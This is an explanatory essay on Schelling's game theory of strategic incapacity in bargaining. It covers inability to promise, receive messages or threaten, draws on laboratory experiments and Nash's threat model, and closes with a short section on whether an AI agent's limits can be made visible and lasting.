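The car park on North and East's street involves no ballot, but North's protection there also came from being unable to promise. That example simplified a pair of games in the 1956 essay, in which both players make a choice in each game. Suppose that either shopkeeper can open on Sundays and take $3,000 of business from the other. Their gains, in thousands of dollars with North's first, are:

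| | East opens on Sundays | East stays closed on Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| North stays closed on Sundays | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| North opens on Sundays | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |

Each man does best by opening, whatever the other does, and neither can threaten anything worse. The car park is still worth $10,000 to each man if both sign, but they have nothing to bargain about there because they want the same thing.

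If the two matters come up together, East can threaten not to sign unless North stays closed on Sundays. North would get $7,000 by giving in and nothing by refusing. Schelling observes that East might as well threaten to burn down North's house, but that threat is illegal and may provoke stubborn resistance. Refusing to sign is legal, and the application gives East an occasion to bring up Sundays.

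As before, this works only if North can bind himself before East signs and East can commit to the threat. North then gets $7,000 and East gets $13,000, instead of $10,000 each.

How much East can make North promise depends on the penalty North can accept. The month has four Sundays, each worth $750 to North, so he must face a penalty of more than $3,000 to bind himself to stay closed on all of them. If the courts would enforce only $2,000, that promise would be worthless, but East could ask for less. A $2,000 penalty is enough to keep North closed on two Sundays, so even a limited ability to promise can cost him $1,500.

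North also loses his protection if the two men have to agree on the car park repeatedly. Suppose both must renew the permit every month, and each renewal is worth $5,000 to each of them. East can say that he will refuse to renew it after any month in which North opens on Sundays, so he no longer needs a promise.

Schelling suggests that a player in North's position could also give each negotiation to a different agent, whose pay depends only on that negotiation. North's agent for Sundays would have no reason to give up $3,000 to save the car park.

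A government could protect North by making contracts for Sunday closing unenforceable. Schelling notes that governments have long discouraged gambling and price-fixing in this way, but warns that doing so can give great power to anyone who can enforce agreements privately. If a local gangster offered to smash North's windows whenever he broke his word, East could demand a promise again, and the gangster would have power over both shopkeepers.

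### The right to be sued

The same inability that protects North would hurt a company that needed to borrow. Suppose a firm needs $100,000 for a project that will bring in $150,000, and a lender wants $110,000 back. If the lender can sue, the firm repays him and keeps $40,000. If he cannot sue, the firm would do better to keep the whole $150,000. The lender foresees this and refuses the loan, so the firm earns nothing. The right to be sued is therefore worth $40,000 to the firm. Schelling gives similar examples of a contractor with no assets to pay damages and a union that cannot bind itself not to strike. Either may lose a bargain it wanted.

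People who cannot make binding promises can sometimes cooperate by taking small steps. Schelling imagines two people who would each give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other did the same, but neither wants to go first. If they take turns giving $10,000, neither risks more than that at any point, and each has a reason to keep going as long as the other does.

Courts can also let people bind themselves to lenders without exposing them to robbers, by refusing to enforce contracts signed under threat. But this works only if the court can tell coerced contracts from voluntary ones. A frightened voter may insist that he sold his vote willingly, and a judge would have difficulty proving otherwise. The secret ballot avoids this problem by making both kinds of bargain impossible, though it also stops voters who would have liked to sell.

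### The captive who cannot promise silence

A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner but fear that the prisoner will identify him. Both would be glad if the prisoner could bind himself to keep quiet. Suppose the kidnapper's loss is 20 if he kills the prisoner, counting the risk of a heavier sentence, 50 if he releases him and the prisoner talks, and 0 if the prisoner stays quiet. The kidnapper then prefers killing the prisoner if he thinks the chance that the prisoner will talk is above 40%. The prisoner may sincerely promise to say nothing, but a prisoner who meant to talk would make the same promise.

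The robber's victim on the road was safe because a robber who could not get a promise had nothing to gain from him. The kidnapper, however, already has a prisoner and must decide what to do with him. Whether being unable to promise helps therefore depends on what the other side would do without a promise.

Schelling's remedy is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper a hold over him. He can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has done nothing of the kind, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. This can go badly wrong, as in John Collier's story "Wet Saturday", which Schelling mentions. A man who overhears a murder is forced at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other evidence, so that the police will blame him if they find the body. Schelling thinks the man should have insisted on evidence that incriminated the murderer too.

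A kidnapping victim who could credibly promise silence might save his life, but if everyone could do so, kidnapping would be safer for kidnappers and probably more common. Ideally, a potential victim would be able to make such a promise, but nobody would know he could until he needed to make it.

Schelling describes motorists in a New York suburb who had a similar advantage. They belonged to a club whose membership card assured a policeman that the driver would keep quiet about a bribe. A driver could hide the card until an officer stopped him, then use it to avoid a ticket. If the police could have recognised members on the road, they could have stopped them first and threatened them with tickets unless they paid.

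## Being unable to receive messages

A firm demand or a threat can influence a bargainer only if it reaches him, so he may gain from being out of reach. If he cannot hear that the other side has committed itself, he may still commit himself too, so the other side may hold back to avoid a clash. A threat that cannot reach him will not change what he does, so it is not worth making.

### Bargaining by letter

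Suppose the house buyer and the seller both belong to the cult whose oaths are binding, and they must negotiate by letter. The buyer wants to swear to pay no more than $16,000, and the seller wants to swear to accept no less than $19,000. The seller is on a ship that will stop at one port, where he can post a letter but cannot collect any, and the buyer knows this.

The seller has to decide whether his letter will contain an oath to $19,000 or leave the price open. The buyer can swear to $16,000 at once, or wait for the seller's letter and then decide. Their gains, with the buyer's first, are:

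| | Seller's letter contains the oath | Seller's letter leaves the price open |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer swears at once | No sale: $0, $0 | $4,000, $1,000 |
| Buyer waits for the letter | $1,000, $4,000 | $4,000, $1,000 |

The buyer loses nothing by waiting. If the letter leaves the price open, he can still swear to $16,000 then, and the seller will find that oath when he gets home. If the letter contains an oath, waiting has saved the sale. The buyer therefore waits. The seller can work this out, so he swears, and the house sells for $19,000.

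If letters could reach the ship, the buyer could swear on Monday and the seller would read the oath before writing his own letter. The seller would then have to sell for $16,000, so being out of reach is worth $3,000 to him. Schelling says this kind of asymmetry may well favour the person who is known to be unable to receive messages.

The seller's advantage disappears if the buyer doesn't know that the ship gets no post. The buyer then swears to a price at once and expects the seller to give in. The seller, who never got the buyer's message, swears to $19,000, and there is no sale.

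A buyer who only suspects that the seller is out of reach may take the same risk. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to this, and suppose that a seller who hears nothing always swears. If the buyer swears at once, he expects $4,000 × (1 − *q*). If he waits, he gets $1,000. He therefore swears whenever *q* is below three-quarters. A seller who is out of reach needs the buyer to be fairly sure of it.

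Schelling notes that someone who cannot get a message through may pretend not to know this, and the buyer could try the same tactic. If he tells the seller's friends about the letter he is about to send to the ship, the seller may hear of it before sailing and fear that the buyer will swear without realising that the oath won't arrive. Leaving the price open gives the seller a certain $1,000, while swearing gives him $4,000, or nothing if the buyer has sworn too. He will leave it open if he thinks there is more than a three-quarters chance that the buyer has already sworn.

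A bargainer may also receive a message but not recognise it as a commitment. If people in the buyer's town use a particular wax seal to mark a commitment, a foreign seller may mistake a buyer's sealed letter for an ordinary offer. A buyer who understands this knows that only his own restraint can prevent a clash.

### Threats that cannot be delivered

Schelling observes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. In the shopkeepers example, East wants to threaten a price war if North stays open until nine. Suppose North tells his assistant to stay open until nine every evening, then spends a month in a cabin with no telephone. East could still sign the contract that commits him to a price war, but North would not hear about it and the assistant would stay open. East would then earn nothing instead of $1,000, so he has no reason to sign, and North earns $2,000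 a week.

As with North's lease, East has to know before he signs that North has left town. If he signs before North leaves, or without knowing that North has gone, there is a price war. North would then have done better to stay at home, hear the threat, close at six and earn $1,000. This is why Schelling warned that it does no good to be out of town when a committed threat arrives. North does not have to hide his motive, however. Schelling says a target who destroys the lines of communication may deter a threat even if everyone can see why he did it.

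Schelling applies the idea to kidnapping with a suggestion he calls "perhaps impractical". A law could require the authorities to confine all of a victim's interested friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping occurred, so the kidnapper would have nobody to send his demand to. The law would have to work very reliably. If a kidnapping cost the kidnapper 10 and the family would pay 100, he would still expect a profit if the chance of confining everyone in time were below 90%. Relatives who wanted to pay would also have good reason not to report the kidnapping, just as families hid payments from the Italian authorities.

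Rotating watchmen and policemen, or assigning them in random pairs, is a less drastic way to make them harder to reach. A burglar who doesn't know who will be on duty on Friday can't threaten or bribe that man on Thursday.

Schelling also gives the example of using outside troops against a riot. Local police may know people in the crowd, understand what they shout, and live where the rioters can find them later. Soldiers from elsewhere are harder to threaten, particularly if they don't speak the language. But the crowd has to realise this before it commits to resisting. Otherwise the soldiers advance, the crowd fights, and both sides suffer.

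### Naming a restaurant and hanging up

The seller at sea could send a message but not receive one. A person can put himself in the same position on purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, a caller names a restaurant and hangs up. His friend may prefer a different restaurant, but if she can't call back, she has to go to the one he named or eat alone.

Suppose each friend gets 2 from eating together at their own favourite restaurant, 1 from eating together at the other's, and nothing from eating alone. If they cannot talk, neither can tell who should give way. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes a model by Joseph Farrell in which two such players behave alike because nothing distinguishes them. With these payoffs, each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They meet with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff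 of only 2/3.

In Farrell's model, the players can also announce their intentions at the same moment. If the announcements fit together, they act on them, and otherwise they are back where they started. With one round of announcements, each names his or her own favourite with probability 4/5. Applied to the two friends, the model gives these results:

| Who can speak | Chance of meeting | Expected gain |
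|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44% | 0.67 each |
| Both, once and at the same time | 62% | 0.93 each |
| Only one of them | 100% | 2 for the speaker, 1 for the listener |

More rounds of announcements would raise each friend's expected gain, but only up to 1, even if the number of rounds were unlimited. The friend who can only listen gets 1 without the extra rounds. She would rather be the speaker, but she still does better than if neither of them could talk.

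Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested this kind of game in the laboratory in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*. The two players preferred different ways of coordinating, but both preferred either way to not coordinating. In some games they could not communicate. In others, one or both could first send a non-binding message saying what they planned to do. Agranov reports in *Communication in Games* that pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both players sent one, and 95% when only one player did. Three rounds of two-way messages led to more coordination than one round, but less than one-way messages.

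The experiment supports Schelling's view that people coordinate more easily when one of them cannot answer back. It does not test whether a bargainer gains by making himself unreachable, because the experimenters decided who could speak. High coordination also doesn't prove that the speaker benefited most, although a listener who believes the message should go where the speaker wants. Agranov describes clearer evidence that the speaker benefits, from groups of three in which somebody had to volunteer for a costly task. When one member could send a message, he usually said that he would not volunteer. One of the others then tended to volunteer, and the sender got all the gains from better coordination.

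One-way messages helped much less in the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. Agranov reports that they raised coordination only from 48% to 53%. Charness points out that a speaker in the restaurant game has no reason to lie about where he is going. But in Chicken, a driver who plans to swerve would still like the other driver to swerve too, so he may announce that he will drive straight on, and the other driver has reason to doubt him. In such a contest, being unable to hear a reply may be little use to a speaker who cannot also bind himself to what he says.

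### Choosing not to know

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports the closest laboratory test of the letter example. Two players, A and B, divided 100 points. A named his demand first, then B named his. If the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. Before A made his demand, B had to decide whether to see it.

If B looks, A can demand 99 and leave B to choose between one point and none. If A knows that B will not look, a large demand is dangerous, and an even split is the obvious way to avoid a clash. But if A doesn't know what B has decided, B gains nothing by refusing to look. Students in Copenhagen played 15 rounds, some in a version where A learned B's decision and some in a version where he did not. The averages were:

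| B's decision | Does A know it? | A's demand | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look | Yes | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| Not to look | Yes | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| To look | No | 59.9 | 33.7 |
| Not to look | No | 59.9 | 21.4 |

Ignorance therefore helped B when A knew about it and hurt him when A did not, as Schelling's argument predicts. Because each B chose whether to look, some of the difference may come from the kind of player who chose ignorance, or from experience in earlier rounds. B also got only about half of the points, whereas the seller at sea got most of the gain. Unlike B, who could not announce anything, the seller could announce an oath that the buyer would read before acting. The experiment shows that visible ignorance can protect a player from a demand made before his own, but not that it lets him set the terms.

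The players took time to see the advantage. Fewer than 40% of the Bs whose decision was visible refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% did towards the end. An earlier draft, *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), suggests that people start out believing that information is good, which is usually true in everyday life, and have to unlearn it.

In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) studied how a player may suffer because he can see the other's commitment. A responder set the smallest offer he would accept. At the same time, a proposer decided whether to see that minimum, for free, before making his offer. A responder who expects the proposer to look should demand nearly everything.

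In practice, the chance to look harmed proposers only a little. Many did not look, and most of those who did refused to offer more than half. The experiment did not test the effect of being visibly unable to receive messages, because the responder set his minimum without knowing whether the proposer would look. But it does suggest that a sense of fairness limits how much a committed player can extract from someone who knows of his commitment.

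A proposer may have good reason to look at a responder's minimum even if proposers would be better off without the chance. Once the responder has set it, knowing it can only help that proposer. But if responders learn that proposers usually look, they can set higher minimums. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007) finds this pattern in a theoretical model, where cheap and reliable information is attractive to each proposer but hurts proposers as a group in the long run.

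Ignorance can also help because people forgive it. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports an experiment in Cologne in which a proposer chose between two offers. One always paid him more, and chance determined whether it was also better for the responder or left her with only €1 to his €6. The responder knew which was the case and could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

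When proposers knew that this offer would be bad for the responder, 9 out of 16 made it, and 11 out of 16 responders were willing to accept it. When proposers could not know, 15 out of 16 made it, and 15 out of 16 responders were willing to accept it. In another version, proposers could choose whether to find out. Responders were willing to accept the bad offer from 58% of those who had chosen not to and 40% of those who had found out, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger, 68% against 40%, when responders could not tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried to find out and failed, but that result is also statistically weak.

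Conrads and Irlenbusch present their results as confirming Schelling's conjecture, but the support is indirect. Their proposers did not know how an offer would affect the responder, whereas the seller at sea does not know what the buyer has sworn to. The buyer gives in because he cannot change the seller's mind, while the responders in the experiment seem to have accepted bad offers because they did not blame the proposer.

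Ignorance of this kind can also hurt a bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 study in which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that informed negotiators made lower offers to people who did not know how much money there was to divide.

### Missed offers and warnings

A bargainer who cannot receive threats usually cannot receive other messages either. Suppose the seller at sea has sworn to accept no less than $19,000, but the buyer has just lost some money and can now pay no more than $18,500. A letter explaining this could have led the seller to ask for less before he swore. Since no letter can reach him, they lose a sale worth a combined $3,500 to them.

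North may also miss a warning while he is in his cabin. If East would profit from a price war, he will start one unless North closes at six. If North heard this warning, he would close and earn $1,000, but in the cabin he earns nothing. Being out of reach costs him $1,000 a week if East has a warning to give, and gains him the same amount if East would otherwise have made a threat. Going to the cabin is worthwhile only if a threat is more likely than a warning.

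If two commitments clash, the parties need to communicate to undo them. A third party may be willing to release one side, or somebody may find an interpretation that lets both retreat without embarrassment, but neither helps a bargainer who cannot hear about it. Similarly, soldiers who don't understand a crowd's threats may not understand its offer to go home.

One-way messages may not be enough even when the parties want the same thing. Two hunters may prefer to hunt a stag together, but each would rather catch a hare alone than wait for a partner who doesn't come. A hunter who cannot hear a reply may settle for a hare because he isn't sure his partner will come. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in Coordination Games*, found that two-way messages always led to the best outcome in a game with a similar, less risky option, while one-way messages did not. Later results are more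 mixed. Agranov finds that one-way messages have generally worked well in such games, while the effect of two-way messages has varied more.

Negotiators can reduce these drawbacks by making themselves unable to receive messages about only certain subjects. Schelling describes tariff talks about cheese and cars in which one country would like to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives have no authority even to take note of other goods, the first country has to save its threat for another occasion, but the two can still exchange offers on cheese and cars.

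But a narrow agenda can also exclude good bargains. Suppose that if the second country lowered its tariff on the first country's wine, the first would gain 5 and the second would lose 2. If the first lowered its tariff on the second's cloth, the second would gain 5 and the first would lose 2. Making both cuts would leave each country 3 better off, but representatives who can discuss only cheese and cars cannot arrange it.

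## Being unable to threaten or retaliate

North's lease, a frozen bank account, a secret ballot and a ship without post all make it harder for others to put pressure on a bargainer. But a bargainer who cannot threaten has lost his own means of pressuring others, and he is as exposed to their threats as before. In the shopkeepers' game, for example, being unable to threaten a price war cost East $1,000 a week and gave him no protection.

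Being unable to threaten should therefore usually leave a bargainer with a worse deal. How much worse depends on what each side could do to the other if the talks failed.

### Nash's threat model

Nash's original solution to the bargaining problem took the disagreement outcome as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to cases in which the players can change that outcome by making threats. Each player first commits to a threat, which he must carry out if they fail to agree. They then bargain, knowing both threats. In a 1950 version of the paper, Nash explained that he had reached his solution in two ways, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

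The result is simplest when the players can pay each other. Suppose they can earn a total of *T* by agreeing, and that without an agreement they would get *d*₁ and *d*₂. Agreement gains them *T* − *d*₁ − *d*₂, which they split equally. The first player's share is therefore

*d*₁ + (*T* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *T*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Only the difference between *d*₁ and *d*₂ affects how the players divide the total. A player may therefore gain by choosing a threat that would hurt him, as long as it would hurt the other player more. Any change in the difference that helps one player hurts the other equally, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game even though the bargaining is not. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) explains that the best threats are found by solving the game in which each payoff is the first player's minus the second's. Each player receives half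 the joint total plus half the value of that game to him.

Suppose North and East could earn $10,000 by supplying a hotel together. Each may also be able to run a smear campaign against the other, which would cost the attacker $1,000 and the victim $4,000. If they neither agree nor attack, both get nothing. An attack shifts the difference between their payoffs by $3,000 in the attacker's favour, whatever the other does, so each threatens to attack if he can.

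| Who can attack | North and East if talks fail | North's share | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only East | −4, −1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Only North | −1, −4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |

North's share is 1.5 smaller if he cannot attack, whether or not East can, and the same would be true of an AI agent in his position. In general, if the attacker loses *c* from an attack and the victim loses *h*, the ability to threaten it is worth (*h* − *c*)/2 to the attacker. If the attacker lost 4 from the campaign and the victim only 1, threatening it would reduce the attacker's share, so a player would lose nothing by being unable to run one.

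Each player gets a share of 5 whether both can attack or neither can, so disarming together would make no difference if the talks always succeeded. If the talks break down one time in ten, two players who can attack expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 each, and two who cannot expect 4.5 each. Both would therefore gain by giving up smear campaigns together. Neither would do so alone, because a player who did would expect only 2.75.

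A harmless bargainer may do even worse in a larger group. *Hodge theoretic reward allocation for generalized cooperative games on graphs* (2021) describes how Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman extended Nash's solution to any number of players. One of their axioms, *balanced threats*, gives every player zero if no coalition has threat power over the others.

Suppose a third shopkeeper, South, joins North and East, and the three could earn 12 together. North cannot attack anyone, and each of the others can attack only one person. Kohlberg and Neyman's method calculates how far ahead of everyone outside it each possible group could finish if the two sides fought. On his own, North would face two attacks and finish 6 behind the others. If he paired with either of them, the pair would finish level with the third shopkeeper. The group of all three has no opponents and earns 12. North's share is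 the average of −6, 0 and 12, which is 2.

| Number who can attack | Share of each harmless player | Share of each player who can attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | |
| One | 3 | 6 |
| Two | 2 | 5 |
| Three | | 4 |

Each player gets 2 more by being able to attack, whatever the others do. But if all three acquire the ability, each gets 4, the same as when none of them had it.

### When the threat does not bind

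Nash's players carry out their threats because the rules of the model require it. In the hotel example, East would have no reason to start a smear campaign after the talks failed, since he would lose 1 and gain nothing. If East cannot bind himself beforehand, North can ignore the threat. The disagreement outcome is then zero for both, and North gets his 5 even though he has no means of attack.

In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's one-off game, but much less of one when the same two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. East might also run a costly campaign against North to impress other people he expects to bargain with. So a harmless party has more to fear from a rival with a reputation to maintain than from one who will never be seen again.

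A bargainer doesn't need to commit in advance to an attack that would benefit him anyway. Suppose the smear campaign would still leave North 4 worse off, but would bring East enough new customers to leave him 1 better off. East will then attack whenever the talks fail. The disagreement outcome is −4 for North and 1 for East, so North's share falls to 2.5.

North could avoid this loss if he could bind himself to answer any attack with a campaign that left East 4 worse off. East would then lose 3 overall by attacking, so he would not attack, and the two would split the 10 evenly. The ability to retaliate would be worth 2.5 to North even though he would never use it.

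### Threats from constrained governments

Many bargainers are only partly free to carry out threats. An elected leader can threaten war, but voters who would suffer in it may remove her from office. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, tested two theories about how this risk affects the countries that such a leader threatens.

One theory is that war does leaders more political damage in a democracy, so other governments should doubt a democracy's threats and resist them more often. The other is that democracy makes bluffing difficult. Opposition parties and a free press reveal how much support a war would have, and voters may punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. The political scientist James Fearon called this punishment *audience costs*. If democracies bluff less, other governments should resist their threats less often.

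In Schultz's model, a challenger demands something worth 1. If the target resists, the challenger must fight or back down. Suppose the challenger would lose 0.4 by fighting and 0.2 by backing down. It would then back down, so its threat is a bluff. If audience costs raised the loss from backing down to 0.6, the challenger would fight. But if democracy also raised the loss from fighting to 0.7, the threat would be a bluff again.

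The target has to guess whether a threat is genuine. If it would lose 0.5 in a war and keep 1 if the challenger backed down, it should resist when it thinks the chance of a genuine threat is below two-thirds. If a government makes 40 threats and would carry out 20 of them, its targets resist every time, so it fights 20 wars and backs down 20 times. A more selective government that makes 15 threats and would carry out 12 gets what it wants all 15 times.

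Schultz examined 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He estimated how the initiator's political system affected the chance that the target would respond with military action. He controlled for the power of both states, whether they shared a border or an alliance, and what the initiator demanded.

Outside the two world wars, targets were significantly less likely to respond militarily when the initiator was a democracy. For example, suppose a minor power demanded a policy change from a neighbouring minor power that was neither a democracy nor an ally. The predicted chance of a military response was 43% if the initiator was not a democracy and 34% if it was. The chance was also 34% if the initiator was a major power but not a democracy, so being a democracy reduced the risk about as much as being a major power did.

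This supports the theory that democracies bluff less, but not conclusively. When Schultz included disputes during the world wars, the estimated effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Democratic leaders may also choose targets that they expect to give way. When Schultz controlled for each target country's general tendency to respond with force, the effect shrank by about a third, which could easily be due to chance. But this check could not detect leaders who picked a good moment to challenge a country that usually resisted. A target may also refuse the demand without taking military action.

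Schultz points out that both theories could be partly right, since democracy might make wars both more burdensome and threats more informative. Either way, the democracies in his data still had armies and sometimes used them. Their experience suggests that a bargainer can accept limits on making threats without weakening the threats that remain, but this doesn't help a bargainer who can't make any.

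### Removing a rival's reason to strike first

Being harmless helps most clearly when it reassures a rival who might otherwise attack out of fear. Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. Attacking first for fear of being attacked is called *pre-emption*.

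Suppose a country would lose 2 by striking first and 10 if its neighbour struck first. If it puts the chance of an attack at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 10*p*, so it strikes if *p* is above one in five. Schelling reaches the same threshold by comparing the extra loss from mistakenly striking, which is 2 here, with the extra loss from mistakenly waiting, which is 8.

If the country thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour will attack, it strikes. If it can see that the neighbour has no weapons, it waits, but it does not have to be certain of this to wait. Suppose it thinks the neighbour may have hidden weapons, and that an armed neighbour would attack 30% of the time. It should wait as long as it puts the chance of hidden weapons below two-thirds, because the overall chance of an attack is then below 20%.

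Schelling's fuller model shows how a country can gain by giving up just its ability to attack by surprise. Two countries, A and B, each get 1 from peace. A surprise attack gives the attacker 0.5 and its victim −0.5, and if both attack, each gets 0. Neither wants a war, but both know there is a 20% chance that A will start one by mistake or through irrationality, and a 60% chance that B will.

If both governments decide to hold back, there is a 32% chance of peace, an 8% chance that only A attacks by mistake, and a 48% chance that only B does. A's expected payoff is 0.32 + 0.04 − 0.24 = 0.12. If A attacks deliberately while B's government means to hold back, A has a 40% chance of achieving surprise, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.20. A therefore prefers to attack. B can foresee this and attacks too, so both get nothing.

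The last row of this table applies the same method to a country that cannot attack at all.

| What A can do | A's payoff if it attacks | A's payoff if it holds back | Outcome for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by surprise | 0.20 | 0.12 | Both attack: 0, 0 |
| Attack, but not by surprise | 0 | 0.08 | Both hold back: 0.08, 0.56 |
| Not attack | | 0.10 | Both hold back: 0.10, 0.70 |

Schelling concludes that a country in A's position should visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares the two countries to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

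This works only if B prefers peace to victory. Suppose the attacker gained 1.2 from a successful surprise attack and the victim lost 1.2. If both countries could attack by surprise, both would attack and get nothing. If A were unable to attack, B would attack anyway, and A would lose 1.2. Being unable to attack protects a country from a rival that would attack only out of fear, but makes it an easier target for one that hopes to gain by attacking.

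Fear can also cause a war that neither government chooses. Schelling found that worrying about each other's worries would not lead two perfectly calculating players to attack. One of them strikes if the known risk of a mistaken attack is high enough, and otherwise both hold back. Nervous people, however, each become more dangerous as the other does.

Warning systems can have the same effect even when nobody is nervous. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A country that fears an attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, so it is more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. Its neighbour then has more to fear and may make its own system more sensitive. If the country could see that its neighbour was unable to attack by surprise, it could safely wait for better evidence.

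### Weapons for striking first and striking back

Schelling wrote that there are "military capabilities we might prefer not to have", but he did not want the United States to give up its ability to retaliate. He distinguished weapons that are most useful in a first strike from weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A missile that sits in the open and can destroy enemy missiles is dangerous to own because it is useful only if its owner fires first, whereas the owner of a missile on a hidden submarine can wait. Schelling thought Americans should perhaps welcome such submarines on both sides and hope that nobody would find a reliable way to detect them.

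Cutting the number of weapons can make an attack more tempting. In Schelling's example, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

| Missiles the country has | Share the enemy must destroy | Missiles the enemy needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over half | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Just over three-quarters | More than 800 |
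| 800 | Just over seven-eighths | More than 2,400 |

If two countries have 800 missiles each, neither can disarm the other without building three times as many. If they agree to cut to 200 each, either could disarm the other by secretly adding a few. Schelling says this example is too simple to justify an arms race, but it shows why the effect of disarmament depends on which ability a country gives up. Giving up the ability to strike first may reassure a rival, but the rival may be tempted to attack a country that can't strike back.

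### Being easier to deal with

A harmless bargainer may also gain when other people can choose their partners. Suppose South has no means of attack and can supply the hotel with either North or East, again for a total of 10. East can threaten South with a smear campaign if they fail to agree on the shares, but North cannot. South would get 3.5 with East and 5 with North, so he chooses North, who also earns 5, and East earns nothing. Weak players in the voting experiment by Ke and colleagues similarly avoided a partner strong enough to take the whole prize.

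But harmlessness attracts partners only if a dangerous rival cannot punish them for leaving. If East can bind himself to smear South for working with North, South would get 5 − 4 = 1 by choosing North, so he would rather take 3.5 from East.

### Withdrawing cooperation

South can take his business elsewhere, which puts pressure on a partner without harming him. A bargainer who cannot attack may still be able to stop cooperating, and if he deals with the same people repeatedly, this can have much of the effect of a threat.

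The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. Suppose North and East supply the hotel every month, and each can do his share of the work or cheat. Their gains, with North's first, are:

| | East cooperates | East cheats |
|---|---|---|
| North cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
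| North cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once, both cheat and get 1. If they expect to continue, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then withdraw his cooperation for good. Let *w* be the weight that East gives to next month's gains compared with this month's. It may be below one because he is impatient or because the hotel may close. If he always cooperates, he gets

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

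If he cheats now, he gets 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good if *w* is one half or more. When *w* is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9; when *w* is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

North does not need to bind himself to this response, because once he expects East to cheat, he gets 1 by cheating too and nothing by cooperating. A smear campaign, by contrast, would lower his payoff by 1 and gain him nothing. Myerson explains that such promises and threats are credible when each leads to behaviour that neither player would want to change on his own.

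The players may not need a long future together. In Myerson's example, two people play a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating a friendly partner brings an extra 20. They then play a second game, in which they get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. In this game, each does best by doing what he expects the other to do. They can therefore agree to be friendly in the second game if nobody cheated in the first, and aggressive otherwise, so a cheat gains 20 but later loses 30. If the second game were another prisoner's dilemma, this agreement would fail, because both would cheat in the last round whatever had happened before.

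Permanent withdrawal is a harsh response to what may have been a mistake. If East's van breaks down and North takes this for cheating, each loses 2 in every remaining month. North could instead withdraw for two months and then start again. This deters cheating if *w* + *w*² is at least 1, which requires *w* to be at least about 0.62. Withdrawing for a single month would be enough only if East cared about next month as much as this one.

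Losing the ability to withdraw would hurt North badly. If the law required him to do his share whatever East did, East could cheat every month and take 5, leaving North with nothing. If North can stop working but cannot run smear campaigns, he can still get 3 a month.

Withdrawing cooperation cannot always replace a threat, because it takes from a rival only what cooperation was giving him. It cannot deter a stranger who gains nothing from the relationship. With *w* at 0.8, future cooperation with North is worth only 8 more to East than a future in which both cheat. If East could steal 20 from North in a single night, the prospect of losing that 8 would not stop him.

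A rival who can commit himself to an attack may also deter the other side from withdrawing cooperation. Suppose East cheats every month and binds himself to run a smear campaign in any month when North stops cooperating. North gets 0 if he keeps working and 1 − 4 = −3 if he stops. He therefore keeps working, and East collects 5 a month without ever running the campaign.

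## Whether an AI agent's incapacity can be made visible and lasting

North could rely on his lease because East could read it and the landlord would not release him cheaply. If an AI agent bargained for North, he or the company that supplied it might change its software overnight without telling anyone. Two of the five premises behind North's protection are therefore especially hard for an AI agent to meet, namely that the other side knows about the incapacity and that nobody can cancel it.

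### Three ways of being unable

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides a current AI agent into three parts. A large language model plans. A harness turns the model's output into actions, and may stop to ask a person for approval. A scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. Someone who calls such an agent "unable" to pay a ransom could mean that it has no access to money, that its developer trained it to refuse, or only that its owner has announced that it won't pay.

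| Why the agent won't pay | Who can undo this | What undoing it costs | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the tool, funds or authority | Whoever controls the software or the account | Perhaps a few minutes of an engineer's time | Whether a bank or other outsider confirms the limit |
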